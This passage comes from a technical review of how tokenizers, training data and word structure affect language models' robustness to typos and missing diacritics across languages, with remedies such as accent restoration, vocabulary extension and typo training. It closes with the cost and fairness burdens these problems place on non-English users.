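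Differences between individual tokenizers are uncertain, however. When the researchers trained the Llama version from three random starts, its average drop ranged from 24% to 27%. Nine of the 14 tokenizers fall within that range. They also retrained four models on identical text instead of equal numbers of tokens. The noise gap for Gemma's tokenizer shrank from 9 points to 3, while the gap for Qwen's grew from 7 to 10. BLOOM's gap of zero may therefore be partly luck. The overall pattern is more reliable, since the other 13 models all had a gap, and it still averaged about 7 points across the four retrained models.

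### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models provide another test, because they have no learned vocabulary that could favour English. A typo changes only the bytes of the affected letters. ByT5's premiums are fairly even, from 0.94 for Chinese to 1.72 for Farsi. If unequal vocabularies were the whole cause, ByT5's noise gap should nearly disappear.

The gap was 4 points, compared with an average of about 6 for all 14 models. With wrong keys, ByT5's model lost less in Turkish (13%) than in English (19%), but more in Farsi (26%). The vocabulary may therefore contribute to the gap in Turkish, while something else seems to contribute to it in Farsi.

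Released byte-level models were less robust than one might expect from this result. BLT-1B lost 6% under English noise and 23% under noise in other languages, a larger gap than in any of the 14 TokSuite models. Bolmo-1B lost 23% in English, more than any of the 14. Both models learn to group bytes into longer units, which Altıntaş and colleagues describe as a learned form of tokenization. But both were also trained differently from the TokSuite models, so the grouping may not be why they were less robust.

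On clean text, a byte-level model can do better than a BPE model in languages related to English. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared two such models, both trained mostly on English. On translated exam questions, the byte-level model scored about 3 points higher in Germanic languages such as German and Dutch, and about 4 points higher in Romance languages such as Spanish and French. Bytes may make it easier to use spelling patterns that the languages share, but the two models also had different designs, which may also explain the gap. The study's multilingual tests did not measure robustness.

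### Fertility and accuracy on clean text

Much of the evidence against high token counts concerns accuracy on clean text. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models in five subjects and fitted a line relating fertility (tokens per word) to accuracy for each of the 50 combinations. Accuracy tended to fall as fertility rose in all 50, and the relationship was statistically significant in 24. But languages with little training text also tend to have high fertility, and according to the paper, its results probably reflect both fertility and the amount of training text.

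The relationship is much weaker when researchers vary the tokenizer itself. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, analysed 159 models, including those of TokSuite, in nine languages. The tokenizer mattered, as the best and worst TokSuite models differed by an average of 4.5 points on clean tests. Yet none of 29 measures, including fertility, reliably predicted which tokenizer would do better. The strongest overall correlation was 0.27, and almost every measure correlated with higher scores on some tasks and lower scores on others.

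Lopardo and colleagues also point out that the TokSuite comparison is flawed because its models differ in size as well as in tokenizer. A larger vocabulary needs more token vectors, so the models' total size ranges from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

*TokEval* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about predicting clean performance. In its controlled experiments, measures of how evenly and predictably a tokenizer uses its tokens had correlations of up to 0.80 with how well a model predicted text. It also cites a study by Lesci and colleagues, where giving a piece of text its own token, rather than splitting it in two, raised its probability by up to 17 times. Tokenization can therefore affect a model greatly, even if fertility is a poor predictor of that effect.

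### The amount of training text

The most obvious rival explanation is that models are trained on far more English. The training data for all 14 TokSuite models contained more than twice as many English tokens as tokens of any other language. This imbalance alone could produce a gap with every tokenizer, and the study cannot rule it out.

Altıntaş and colleagues also tested released models, some of which share a tokenizer with a TokSuite model. The table gives the relative drops under noise for these pairs, which show how much robustness can vary when the tokenizer stays the same.

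| Tokenizer | TokSuite: English | TokSuite: other | Released model | Released: English | Released: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 16% | 25% | Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 | 15% | 24% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen 3 | 16% | 23% | Qwen3-1.7B | 6% | 18% |

The released models were trained for much longer than their TokSuite counterparts. Gemma-2-2B, for example, was trained on about two trillion tokens, roughly 20 times as many. In each pair, the English loss was lower by about half or more in the released model, while the loss in other languages was lower by at most a quarter. The gap therefore widened although the tokenizer was the same, most of all for Gemma, where it doubled from 9 points to 18.

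This is the best evidence here that training affects the robustness gap. It does not show that the amount of training text is the reason, because the models also differ in size, design and the kind of text they were trained on. The comparison may understate the gap, because Llama-3.2-1B answered only 45% of the clean Farsi questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall far before reaching chance.

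The WikiTypo study gives mixed evidence on whether more training text makes a model more robust. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that mT5 models were the most robust mainly because they had the most training text. But Falcon and BLOOM were less robust than the older mBERT, even though they had more of it. A language's share of the text also does not reliably predict how fragile a model will be in that language. mT5's training collection had about 114 times as much English text as Hindi, and mBERT's had more than 70 times as much. After correcting for the number of errors, the largest mT5 lost more accuracy in Hindi, while mBERT lost more in English.

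### The rarity of misspelled text

Models may also need training text that contains the errors. Okewunmi and colleagues offered this as part of the reason for the gap in Yoruba. If most of the web text in a model's training is in English, most of the typos probably are too. Another language could then have plenty of clean text but few examples of its common mistakes.

The TokSuite results fit this explanation fairly well. Pinyin and fully marked Farsi, which are rare in ordinary text, hurt performance a lot, while wrong accents, which Italians often type, hurt it little. The training text may also matter. TokSuite used collections filtered for quality, which probably contain few typos in any language. This could be why the average noise gap was smaller in TokSuite (6 points) than in the released models (10 points), whose training text was probably more varied.

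These results concern robustness, but they are indirect because the researchers did not count the misspellings in each language's training text. Training changes can improve robustness without a new tokenizer, as instruction tuning did for non-canonical tokens in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

### Word structure

Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, may be harder for language models because of how they build words. They add a separate ending for each piece of meaning, which gives their words many rare forms, whereas fusional languages, such as Italian, often combine several meanings in one ending. A wrong letter in an agglutinative language may turn one ending into another or hide where an ending begins.

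TokSuite allows a comparison between Turkish and Italian, which both use Latin letters. Each had 15 billion training tokens, and accuracy on clean text was similar (76% and 81%). Wrong keys, spelling errors and grammar errors did more harm in Turkish, but the other typos did more harm in Italian. Different people wrote the errors for each language, so they may not have been equally severe.

Most research on word structure measures performance on clean text. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, first confirmed that models do worse in agglutinative languages. One of their measures was perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token. They then tested three possible causes:

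- Tokenizers might cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. In fact, they hit the boundary between stem and ending more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%).
- Tokenizers might need more tokens. Agglutinative texts did take 3.5% more, but token counts did not predict perplexity.
- The models might have had less information to learn from, since equal file sizes do not mean equal content.

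Arnett and Bergen tested the third cause using models whose training text had been scaled by the byte premium, which is the size of a text in bytes in one language divided by the size of its English translation. A language with a byte premium of 3 got three times as many bytes as English. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that differences in the amount of data, not word structure, explain the performance gap.

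Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute this conclusion in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. The newer models also had larger vocabularies and covered different languages, so any of these changes could have shrunk the difference. A result that narrowly misses significance does not show that there is no difference. They also argue that perplexities in different languages are not comparable. In their invented example, a Spanish question has a perplexity of 20. Its English translation has a perplexity of 22 if it begins "Do you know how to" and 18 if it begins "Can you", so the translator's choice determines which language looks easier.

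Poelman and colleagues suggest that agglutinative languages may be harder for language models because more tokens can follow each token within a word. Their measure of this variety is 2.12 for English and 7.14 for Finnish. This variety might also make it harder to guess the intended word after a typo, but neither paper tested robustness.

### Weaker knowledge of the language

A typo can also do more harm because the model was already unsure of the answer. In the French tests of Qwen and Gemma, most of the newly wrong answers came from questions where the top two options had been close. TokSuite shows a similar pattern across languages. Wrong keys did the most harm in Farsi and Turkish, which also had the lowest clean accuracy, at 78% and 76%, compared with 81% in Italian, 92% in Chinese and 95% in English.

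Yet the model with TokenMonster's tokenizer had the lowest clean accuracy and lost the least, so low accuracy does not always mean low robustness. Making a model stronger does not necessarily close the gap either. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama version at three sizes:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Noise: English | Noise: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 78% | 20% | 26% |
| 1 billion | 87% | 15% | 24% |
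| 7 billion | 93% | 9% | 14% |

The losses fell by about half from the smallest model to the largest, both in English and in the other languages, but the gap hardly changed, going from 6 points to 5. Greater ability seems to protect against noise in general. A fairer test of this explanation would compare only questions that a model answers with equal confidence in both languages.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

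Altıntaş and colleagues say that changing one design factor at a time was beyond the scope of their study. An experiment on the robustness gap would need to train new models and vary three things independently:

- Tokenizer: one trained mostly on English, or one with a premium near 1 for every language.
- Amount of text: mostly English, or equal content in every language.
- Misspellings: more common in the English training text, or equally common in every language.

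This gives eight combinations, and three random starts for each would require 24 models. The test would use the same questions in every language, with equally severe errors, and compare questions that the model had answered with similar confidence before the errors. The tokenizer's contribution would be

tokenizer effect = average gap with the English-heavy tokenizer − average gap with the balanced one

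If the gap between English and another language is 9 points with the English-heavy tokenizer and 7 with the balanced one, the tokenizer accounts for 2 points. Researchers can estimate the effects of training text and misspellings in the same way. They cannot change a language's word structure, but they can include several languages of each type. If a gap remained in agglutinative languages such as Turkish after everything else was balanced, it would point to word structure.

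A first step that needs less compute would be to retrain one TokSuite model with the English and Turkish shares swapped, giving Turkish 40 billion tokens and English 15 billion. If the amount of text is the main cause, the Turkish disadvantage should shrink or reverse. Each of the original models took three to five days to train on a single machine with eight processors.

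## Methods for narrowing the gap

Developers can try to reduce the robustness gap without knowing exactly what causes it. They can correct text before it reaches the model, change the tokenizer, or change the training. Most of these methods raise some scores, but a method narrows the gap only if it prevents more accuracy loss in other languages than in English. Only one of the experiments below measured accuracy losses from typos in both English and other languages before and after applying a method, and it used an older model.

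### Restoring accents

The most direct remedy for missing diacritics is to restore them automatically. A restoration program uses the words around "igba" in a Yoruba sentence to choose between "ìgbà" (time), "igbá" (calabash) and the other possibilities. Gali and Muhammad built such a program, Yo-ByT5, by fine-tuning the byte-level model ByT5 on 46,313 Yoruba sentences with all their diacritics. A byte-level model suits the task because the program mostly has to copy its input and add a few marks.

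They tested it on 3,330 other sentences. The table compares it with the strongest alternative, a version of mT5-base trained for the same task, and with gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model given one example in its prompt.

| | Parameters | Marked letters with wrong marks | Errors per 100 words | Errors that changed the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yo-ByT5 | 300 million | 10.1% | 14.9 | 0.8% |
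| mT5-base | 582 million | 10.3% | 14.5 | 26.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 28.4% | 36.8 | 22.9% |

The last column covers errors where the program replaced, dropped or added a word instead of only choosing the wrong marks. Multiplying the last two columns gives roughly four such changes per hundred words for mT5-base, eight per hundred for gpt-oss-120b and one per 800 words for Yo-ByT5. Reading bytes does not guarantee this result. Another program based on the same ByT5 model changed the wording in 60% of its errors. Gali and Muhammad attribute this to its training.

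The risk of changed wording rises with text length. The general-purpose model kept the wording intact in 53% of sentences under 60 characters but only 3% of those with 240 or more. Most of this decline would occur even if every word were equally likely to be changed. At eight changes per hundred words, a 10-word sentence has a 43% chance of staying intact (0.92¹⁰) and a 50-word sentence about 2% (0.92⁵⁰).

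Gali and Muhammad did not give the restored text to another language model, so the effect of restoration on the robustness gap is unknown. It may be small in Yoruba, where Adelani and colleagues found that translation programs did equally well with and without diacritics. Restoration could help more in Vietnamese, where removing diacritics lowered the scores of the models that Ha and colleagues tested by at least 9.5 points. Another limitation is that about 78% of Yo-ByT5's training sentences come from the Bible, while the writing most likely to lack diacritics is informal.

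General-purpose models can do better in languages with more text. Nadăs and Diosan (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts*, removed the diacritics from 2,000 Romanian passages and asked models from 2023 and 2024 to restore them. Their score averages eight measures of how closely the letters and words match the original. Leaving the text unchanged already earns 0.810, because most Romanian letters have no marks. The share of the possible improvement that a model achieves is therefore

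improvement = (score − 0.810) ÷ (1 − 0.810)

GPT-4o scored 0.964, achieving 81% of the possible improvement, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.904, achieving 49%. Llama 3 8B scored 0.766 and Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.608, both lower than the unchanged text. In a separate analysis of half the passages, Mixtral added about 16 marks per passage, while GPT-4o added about six.

A model that restores accents well has probably understood the text without them, so a separate correction step may mainly help weaker models. Results on the Indian health messages fit this idea. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the romanized messages into native script, Qwen3-80B did almost as well on them as on messages that people had written in native script. This nearly closed the gap between romanized and native-script text in the same languages, but it required a second, stronger model.

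### Correcting French spelling

Yu and colleagues did test whether correction improves a model's answers. They ran their French questions through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, and accepted its first suggestion only if it did one of three things:

- restored an apostrophe
- restored accents without changing any letters
- replaced a single letter, other than the first, with one from a neighbouring key

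The table shows accuracy on the original questions, on the versions with heavy errors, and on those versions after correction.

| | Original | Heavy errors | Corrected | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96% | 72.17% | 73.10% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39% | 77.08% | 77.86% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.65% | 79.97% | 80.30% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41% | 61.07% | 61.70% | 47% |
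| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86% | 74.70% | 74.91% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66% | 78.04% | 78.27% | 37% |

Correction recovered about half the loss in four of the six models, but this was less than one point because the loss was so small. With light errors, Gemma-3-12B did slightly worse after correction. The test also favoured the checker because its three rules match the three kinds of error the researchers introduced. People also drop and double letters, which these rules would not repair.

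There was no English comparison. Spelling correction would narrow the gap if only French users had it, but English also has good spelling checkers. Offering correction to everyone could widen the gap for languages with poor checkers or none.

### Calibrating probabilities

Yu and colleagues combined correction with calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that they better match how often it is right. Their method divides the model's score s for each option by a number T, called the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

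probability of an option = e^(s/T) ÷ the sum of e^(s/T) over all options

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a model gives one option 90% and the other 10%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each, which gives a ratio of 3 to 1, or 75% and 25%. The Brier score then improves from 1.62 to 1.125 if the favoured option is wrong, but worsens from 0.02 to 0.125 if it is right. Raising the temperature therefore helps only a model that is too confident. It never changes which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

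The researchers chose each model's temperature using 840 clean questions and found that it also worked on text with errors. These are the Brier scores for two models on the heavy versions, where lower is better:

| | No remedy | Correction | Calibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.388 | 0.378 | 0.384 | 0.374 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.379 | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.316 |

Using both gave the best Brier score for all six models at both noise levels. But most of Gemma's improvement has little to do with spelling errors. The average difference between its confidence and its accuracy was already 16.4 points on clean text, and heavy errors raised it only to 16.6. Calibration mainly reduces this existing difference, so it would probably help on clean text as well.

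### When correction changes the meaning

A corrector can also replace spelling that the writer intended. For example, the Yoruba word "igba" is already correct when it means "two hundred". If a program changes it to "ìgbà", the model receives the wrong word instead of an ambiguous one, and can no longer use the rest of the sentence to work out which word the writer meant.

One safeguard for accent restoration is to remove the marks from both versions and compare them:

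unmarked(corrected text) = unmarked(original text)

If the program's input and output differ after diacritics are removed from both, the program has changed the wording and the system can reject its output. Yu and colleagues' second rule works this way. The check would catch nearly all the wording changes that mT5-base and gpt-oss-120b made, but it cannot catch a wrong tone mark. It also doesn't work for correcting typos, because the letters have to change.

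Dialect is harder to protect from unwanted correction, because a checker that knows only standard German could treat a sentence in Bernese German as a series of mistakes and rewrite it. The same could happen to "ko", the informal Vietnamese spelling of "không", or to loanwords in Yoruba. None of the correction experiments above measured how often this happens. A system could reduce the risk by giving the model both the original and the corrected text, though this would use more tokens.

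### Adding vocabulary

Developers can reduce fragmentation in a finished model by adding tokens for a badly served language. They have to decide which tokens to add and what vector to give each one. The usual approach is to continue BPE on text in that language and give each new token the average of its old pieces' vectors. Mehta and colleagues developed a method called FragMend that instead looks for words and parts of words that the model already assembles internally:

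1. Run the model on text in the language, using the existing tokens.
2. Take the running vector at each piece of a word and insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. If the output begins with the combined pieces, the model has already put them together.
3. Add those pieces to the vocabulary as one token. Its starting vector comes from the earliest layer where the test succeeded, converted into the form that the model expects as input.
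4. Train only the vectors of the new tokens and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

FragMend builds on the repetition test of Kaplan and colleagues, whose version adds only whole words to the model's vocabulary. FragMend can also add parts of words, which are useful because they occur in many words. For example, the name "Layla" normally takes three tokens, "L", "ay" and "la". The model had assembled "Lay" by the first layer and the whole name by the fifth, so FragMend can add both.

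New tokens can also make fragmentation worse, because common software applies them before the normal merges. If "development" normally becomes "deve", "lop" and "ment", adding "elop" turns it into "de", "v", "elop" and "ment". Mehta and colleagues reduced this problem by rejecting new tokens shorter than three characters.

They tested the method on Qwen3-30B, changing the vocabulary for one language at a time. The table shows how this affected premiums and accuracy on Belebele, the reading test. The premiums after the change are estimates, calculated from the original premiums and how much the new tokens could shorten the model's own translations.

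| | Premium before | Premium after (estimate) | Reading accuracy before | Reading accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 2.36 | 2.1 | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| Persian | 2.62 | 2.1 | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| Amharic | 4.12 | 2.6 | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| Hindi | 4.46 | 2.8 | 80.9% | 70.8% |
| Gujarati | 6.80 | 4.1 | 79.6% | 68.9% |
| Odia | 9.79 | 5.2 | 81.9% | 63.0% |

Odia's premium fell by almost half, but the model lost 18.9 points on the reading test. Mehta and colleagues call the Odia losses minor, but they are comparing FragMend with the whole-word method, which had itself lost 8.9 points. The model did better at sorting sentences by topic, where Odia fell from 86.0 to 78.5 and Gujarati rose slightly. Continuing BPE in the usual way was far worse, losing up to about 60 points on the topic test in Odia.

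The model also became faster, though less than it could have, with the average time to translate a sentence falling from 9.3 to 7.9 seconds in Hindi and from 19.9 to 17.2 seconds in Odia. Its Hindi output used about 13% fewer tokens. Using the new tokens wherever they fit would have saved 38%, but the model often still wrote words in the old, smaller pieces.

FragMend narrows the gap in token counts but widens the gap in accuracy on clean text, because the English version of the model doesn't need this change. Mehta and colleagues did not test text with typos.

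Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, tried a simpler method without retraining. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a new token for each character that it could previously represent only as several tokens. The plain average of those tokens' vectors was the most reliable starting vector for the new token.

Before the change, the premium was 5.85 for Bengali, 8.44 for Telugu and 15.13 for Shan. Churchill and Skiena do not report premiums after the change. An English token holds nearly five characters, so a text of similar length with one token per character would still have a premium of nearly five. The method could therefore lower the premium a lot for Shan but very little for Bengali.

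They compared the model's final vectors for each sentence before and after the change, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Similarity averaged 0.81 over 12 languages, ranging from 0.62 for Amharic to 0.98 for traditional Chinese. They did not measure accuracy either, and they point out that a high similarity means little on its own, because a model may give similar vectors to very different sentences. The new tokens would also compete with the old pieces when the model writes, so one of their suggestions is to use the new tokens only for reading.

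### Fairer tokenizers and byte-level models

Developers training a new model can give it a fairer tokenizer. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) adapts BPE for this purpose, and Sarvam-30B's tokenizer achieves low premiums for Indian languages. But premiums hardly predicted the robustness gap in TokSuite, so equal token counts may not make models equally robust.

Other designs remove the learned vocabulary, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists several of them. ByT5 reads bytes and CANINE reads code points. MYTE replaces the standard bytes with an encoding based on parts of words, to treat languages more equally. The Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into longer patches to save computation, and *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) continues this work.

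Patching may reintroduce some of the inequality between languages. A small model predicts each byte from those before it, and a new patch starts wherever the prediction is too uncertain. If the small model was trained on little Odia text, its predictions will be uncertain more often, and it may split Odia into more patches than English. Better training data for the small model could reduce the difference, but the design does not remove it.

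The evidence that byte-level models narrow the gap is mixed, since ByT5's gap in TokSuite was only a little smaller than average and the released Byte Latent Transformer's was much larger.

### Training on many tokenizations

Fine-tuning can also help a model handle unusual tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned a model on 1,116 English science questions, each repeated up to 30 times with different tokenizations. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model's scores before fine-tuning match those of Qwen3-8B.

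In the most successful version, every group of ten copies contained one with the canonical tokens, one split into single characters, and eight split into increasing numbers of tokens, from about the canonical number to three times as many. The table compares this version with one that used 30 identical copies, to show how much of the improvement comes from additional training alone. The scores are averages over all the test languages.

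| Training | Canonical tokens | Random tokens | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 identical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies with varied tokens | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Accuracy with random tokens rose by 3.0 points, but identical copies alone accounted for 1.9 of those points. The model's sensitivity did not improve, since its relative drop in accuracy stayed almost the same and its absolute drop grew from 6.5 to 7.0 points. Varied tokens seem mainly to keep the model from becoming more dependent on its canonical tokens, as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

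Ghosh and Jyothi call this method an effective way to reduce sensitivity to tokenization. It gave more correct answers with random tokens, and English examples helped in other languages too. But it mostly raised all the scores together, and these averages cannot show whether the gap between English and the other languages changed. The test also contained no typos.

### Training on typos

The most direct evidence comes from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, who fine-tuned BLOOM to pick out names in text. They trained one version on clean sentences and another on sentences with simulated keyboard errors, then tested both versions on text with and without errors. The table gives F1 scores.

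| | Clean training: clean test | Clean training: typos | Drop | Typo training: clean test | Typo training: typos | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.68 | 39.56 | 6.12 | 43.45 | 40.09 | 3.36 |
| Spanish | 66.39 | 56.75 | 9.64 | 64.41 | 59.49 | 4.92 |
| French | 62.23 | 53.05 | 9.18 | 60.01 | 54.68 | 5.33 |

The robustness gap narrowed from 3.5 to 1.6 points for Spanish and from 3.1 to 2.0 points for French. The relative gap was small from the start. It fell from about 1 percentage point to zero for Spanish and hardly changed for French.

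The drop in scores caused by typos shrank partly because scores on text with typos rose and partly because scores on clean text fell. In English, the drop shrank by 2.76 points, but 2.23 of those came from lower accuracy on clean text, and accuracy on text with typos rose by only half a point. In Spanish, the score with typos rose by 2.7 points and the clean score fell by 2.0. In French, the score with typos rose by 1.6 points and the clean score fell by 2.2.

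The method helped more outside English, but it made the model worse on correctly typed text in every language. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy sentences might reduce that loss, since this version of the model trained only on noisy ones. The result covers only one older model, one task and three languages written in Latin script, and the test used the same kind of typo as the training.

### Shorter sequences or more stable tokens

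Adding vocabulary allows longer tokens, whereas reading bytes splits text into shorter units. Longer tokens save computation, especially in languages whose text is split into the most tokens. Because part of the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, an Odia text with 9.8 times as many tokens as its English version needs about 96 times as much of that computation. With 5.2 times as many tokens, it needs about 27 times as much.

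The Turkish results in TokSuite suggested that short tokens are more stable, because a typo leaves more of them unchanged. Adding long Odia tokens could therefore make a model cheaper to use but more sensitive to errors in its input.

Altıntaş and colleagues found the same trade-off in ByT5, which resisted many kinds of error but needed the most tokens per word in every language. They suggest looking for a compromise, such as BPE dropout, which skips some merges at random during training. "Lowest" might be split into "low" and "est" one time and into "lo", "w" and "est" another. After training, the model uses only the canonical tokens, so its sequences stay short. Ghosh and Jyothi's fine-tuning applies a similar idea to an already trained model, with the limited results described above.

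*Kronecker Embeddings* describes another compromise, which keeps an ordinary tokenizer, and so the same number of tokens, but replaces the usual table of vectors with vectors built from each token's bytes. The spelling of a token then affects what the model receives. A typo could still split a word in new places, but the byte-based vectors could help the model recognise that the new pieces resemble the old ones.

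## What the gap means for fairness between language users

A tokenizer that makes Odia cheaper to process may not help an Odia speaker who makes typos, because cost and accuracy are separate problems. People who use a model in a language other than English can face three disadvantages:

- lower accuracy on clean text
- a larger loss of accuracy on text as people really type it, which is the robustness gap
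- a higher cost for the same content, because it takes more tokens

The following invented figures show how these add up for one person. Two people send the same 100 questions to the same model, one in English and one in another language.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean text | 90% | 80% |
| Drop with ordinary typing | 2 points | 6 points |
| Correct answers | 88 | 74 |
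| Tokenization premium | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of 100 questions | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost per correct answer | 1.14 cents | 2.70 cents |

The second person gets 14 more wrong answers, ten from the lower clean accuracy and four from the robustness gap, and pays 2.4 times as much for each correct one. That figure is the product of three ratios, for the premium, the clean accuracy and the share of accuracy that survives the errors:

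2 × (90 ÷ 80) × (88/90 ÷ 74/80) ≈ 2.4

Most of the difference in cost comes from the premium. A tokenizer with no premium would halve this person's bill, but the 14 extra wrong answers would remain unless it also made the model more accurate. For someone asking about a medicine, those errors matter far more than the extra dollar.

### Money, delay and lost context

*The African Language Tax* converts token counts into monetary costs. It ran 11 tokenizers on 1,012 professionally translated sentences in 19 African languages and divided each language's fertility by that of English. With the tokenizer that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, the average ratio was 1.76 for languages written in Latin script and 7.08 for Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script. The ratio was 8.92 for N'Ko, a West African script.

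The costs below are for a chatbot that answers a million queries a month, reading and writing 1,000 words each time. The price is $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The last column gives the number of words that fit into a 128,000-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

| | Fertility relative to English | Cost per year | Words in the window |
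|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $183,000 | 105,000 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | $247,000 | 78,000 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | $339,000 | 57,000 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | $412,000 | 47,000 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | $1,345,000 | 14,000 |
| N'Ko | 8.92 | $1,630,000 | 12,000 |

Delay grows in the same proportion because a model generates one token after another. At the same number of tokens per second, 100 words of Amharic take 7.36 times as long to generate as 100 words of English.

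The study presents these figures as the cost of the same content, but it calculates the cost of 1,000 words in each language, and the amount of content in 1,000 words varies between languages. Petrov and colleagues instead compared token counts for whole translations. With GPT-4's tokenizer, they found premiums of 2.96 for Yoruba and 2.00 for Hausa, while the fertility ratios for that tokenizer are 2.55 and 1.74. Both languages therefore seem to need about 15% more words than English. The same correction would raise Yoruba's 1.85 to roughly 2.15. Zulu words carry more content, so Zulu's true premium is probably lower than 2.26.

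The high Ethiopic figures are avoidable. Gemma 4's tokenizer averages 2.65 for Amharic and Tigrinya, though it helps little with N'Ko (8.73). Running the Amharic chatbot on Gemma 4 would cost about $49,500 a year instead of $1.35 million. Using fewer tokens cuts the bill by a factor of three, and the lower price per token cuts it by a further factor of nine. Amharic on Gemma 4 is much cheaper than English on GPT-5 but still costs 2.5 times as much as English on Gemma 4.

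Câmara counted tokens over whole texts, which avoids the problem with words. He ran the 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights available in all 31 of his languages through seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the premium was 1.23 for Spanish, 1.59 for Quechua, 2.11 for Guarani and 2.31 for Tamil. Two Brazilian Portuguese translations gave 1.15 and 1.22 with the same tokenizer, so small differences between languages mean little.

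Câmara's finding about Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, needs more caution. Tucano had a premium of only 1.61 for Guarani, and he concludes that it is more efficient than the global tokenizers for most Latin-script languages of the Global South. But its tokenizer handles English poorly, which makes all of its premiums look low. Its Portuguese premium is 0.64, so English takes 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56 times as many tokens as Portuguese.

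Suppose that Tucano encodes Portuguese as compactly as GPT-4o encodes English. Guarani then takes 1.61 × 1.56 = 2.5 times as many tokens on Tucano as English does on GPT-4o, which is more than the 2.11 it takes on GPT-4o itself. (Câmara also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the founder of a company that is developing its own tokenizer.)

The extra charge to one person can be tiny. Roy and colleagues estimate it at 18 cents for a thousand short Yoruba programming texts given to GPT-4o as input. The loss of context is a more serious problem. A 128,000-token window holds only about as much content in Yoruba as 54,000 tokens hold in English, so a tutoring program would run out of room for a long lesson much sooner.

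Models aren't necessarily less accurate in languages that need more tokens and so cost more to use. *The African Language Tax* compared its fertility ratios with GPT-4o's published scores in 15 languages and found a correlation of 0.04. Wolof, with a ratio of only 1.52, averaged 37.0% on three benchmarks, while Amharic averaged 59.3%. With so few languages, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could still exist. *The Token Tax* did find such a link, but only 12 of its 50 results remained significant after correcting for the number of statistical tests.

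### Writing in English instead

Many people could avoid the premium by writing in English, but they might then make mistakes that a native speaker would not. The robustness gap is measured between languages, so it leaves out people who write in English as a second language.

In *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) simulated mistakes in the English instruction to translate, so that "Translate this" might become "Tranzlate dhiss", but left the text to be translated unchanged. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, translated 500 passages in each of three language pairs. The researchers then correlated translation quality with how similar the faulty instruction was to the original.

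| Kind of error | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | 0.75 |
| Common misspellings and typos | 0.49 |
| Misspellings with simple phrasing | 0.44 |
| Simple phrasing alone | 0.18 |

A high value means that quality fell consistently as errors increased, though not necessarily by much. Misspellings did more harm than simple or clumsy phrasing, which sometimes helped. The initial choice of instruction made more difference than most realistic errors.

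The translations usually remained sound. Scores fell mainly because the models followed instructions less well, for example by adding "here is your translation" or answering in the wrong language. A user can ignore an extra sentence, but not a translation into the wrong language. The results may also understate the problem for other tasks, because someone who asks for advice makes mistakes in the content of the question as well as in the instruction.

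Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, changed the whole request. They had a model translate real requests for writing help from Chinese into English at four levels of fluency, separately varying content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting). They then had 34 open models respond to 5,000 of these requests and another model rate the responses from 1 to 5.

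A one-level improvement in a single quality was associated with a rating increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase of about 0.21 points. If the effect is the same at every level, going from the lowest to the highest level of one quality could be associated with an increase of up to 0.42 points, about the same as for a model 100 times larger.

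Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to the disadvantage than vocabulary and organisation do. That fits the models' responses, which mirrored a request's weak vocabulary but not its misspellings. It fits the ratings less well, because mechanics and content had the two largest effects on them. Part of the content effect is expected, since a request with fewer details gives a model less to work with. The ratings are also imprecise, with a correlation of only 0.55 between the judging model's scores and people's.

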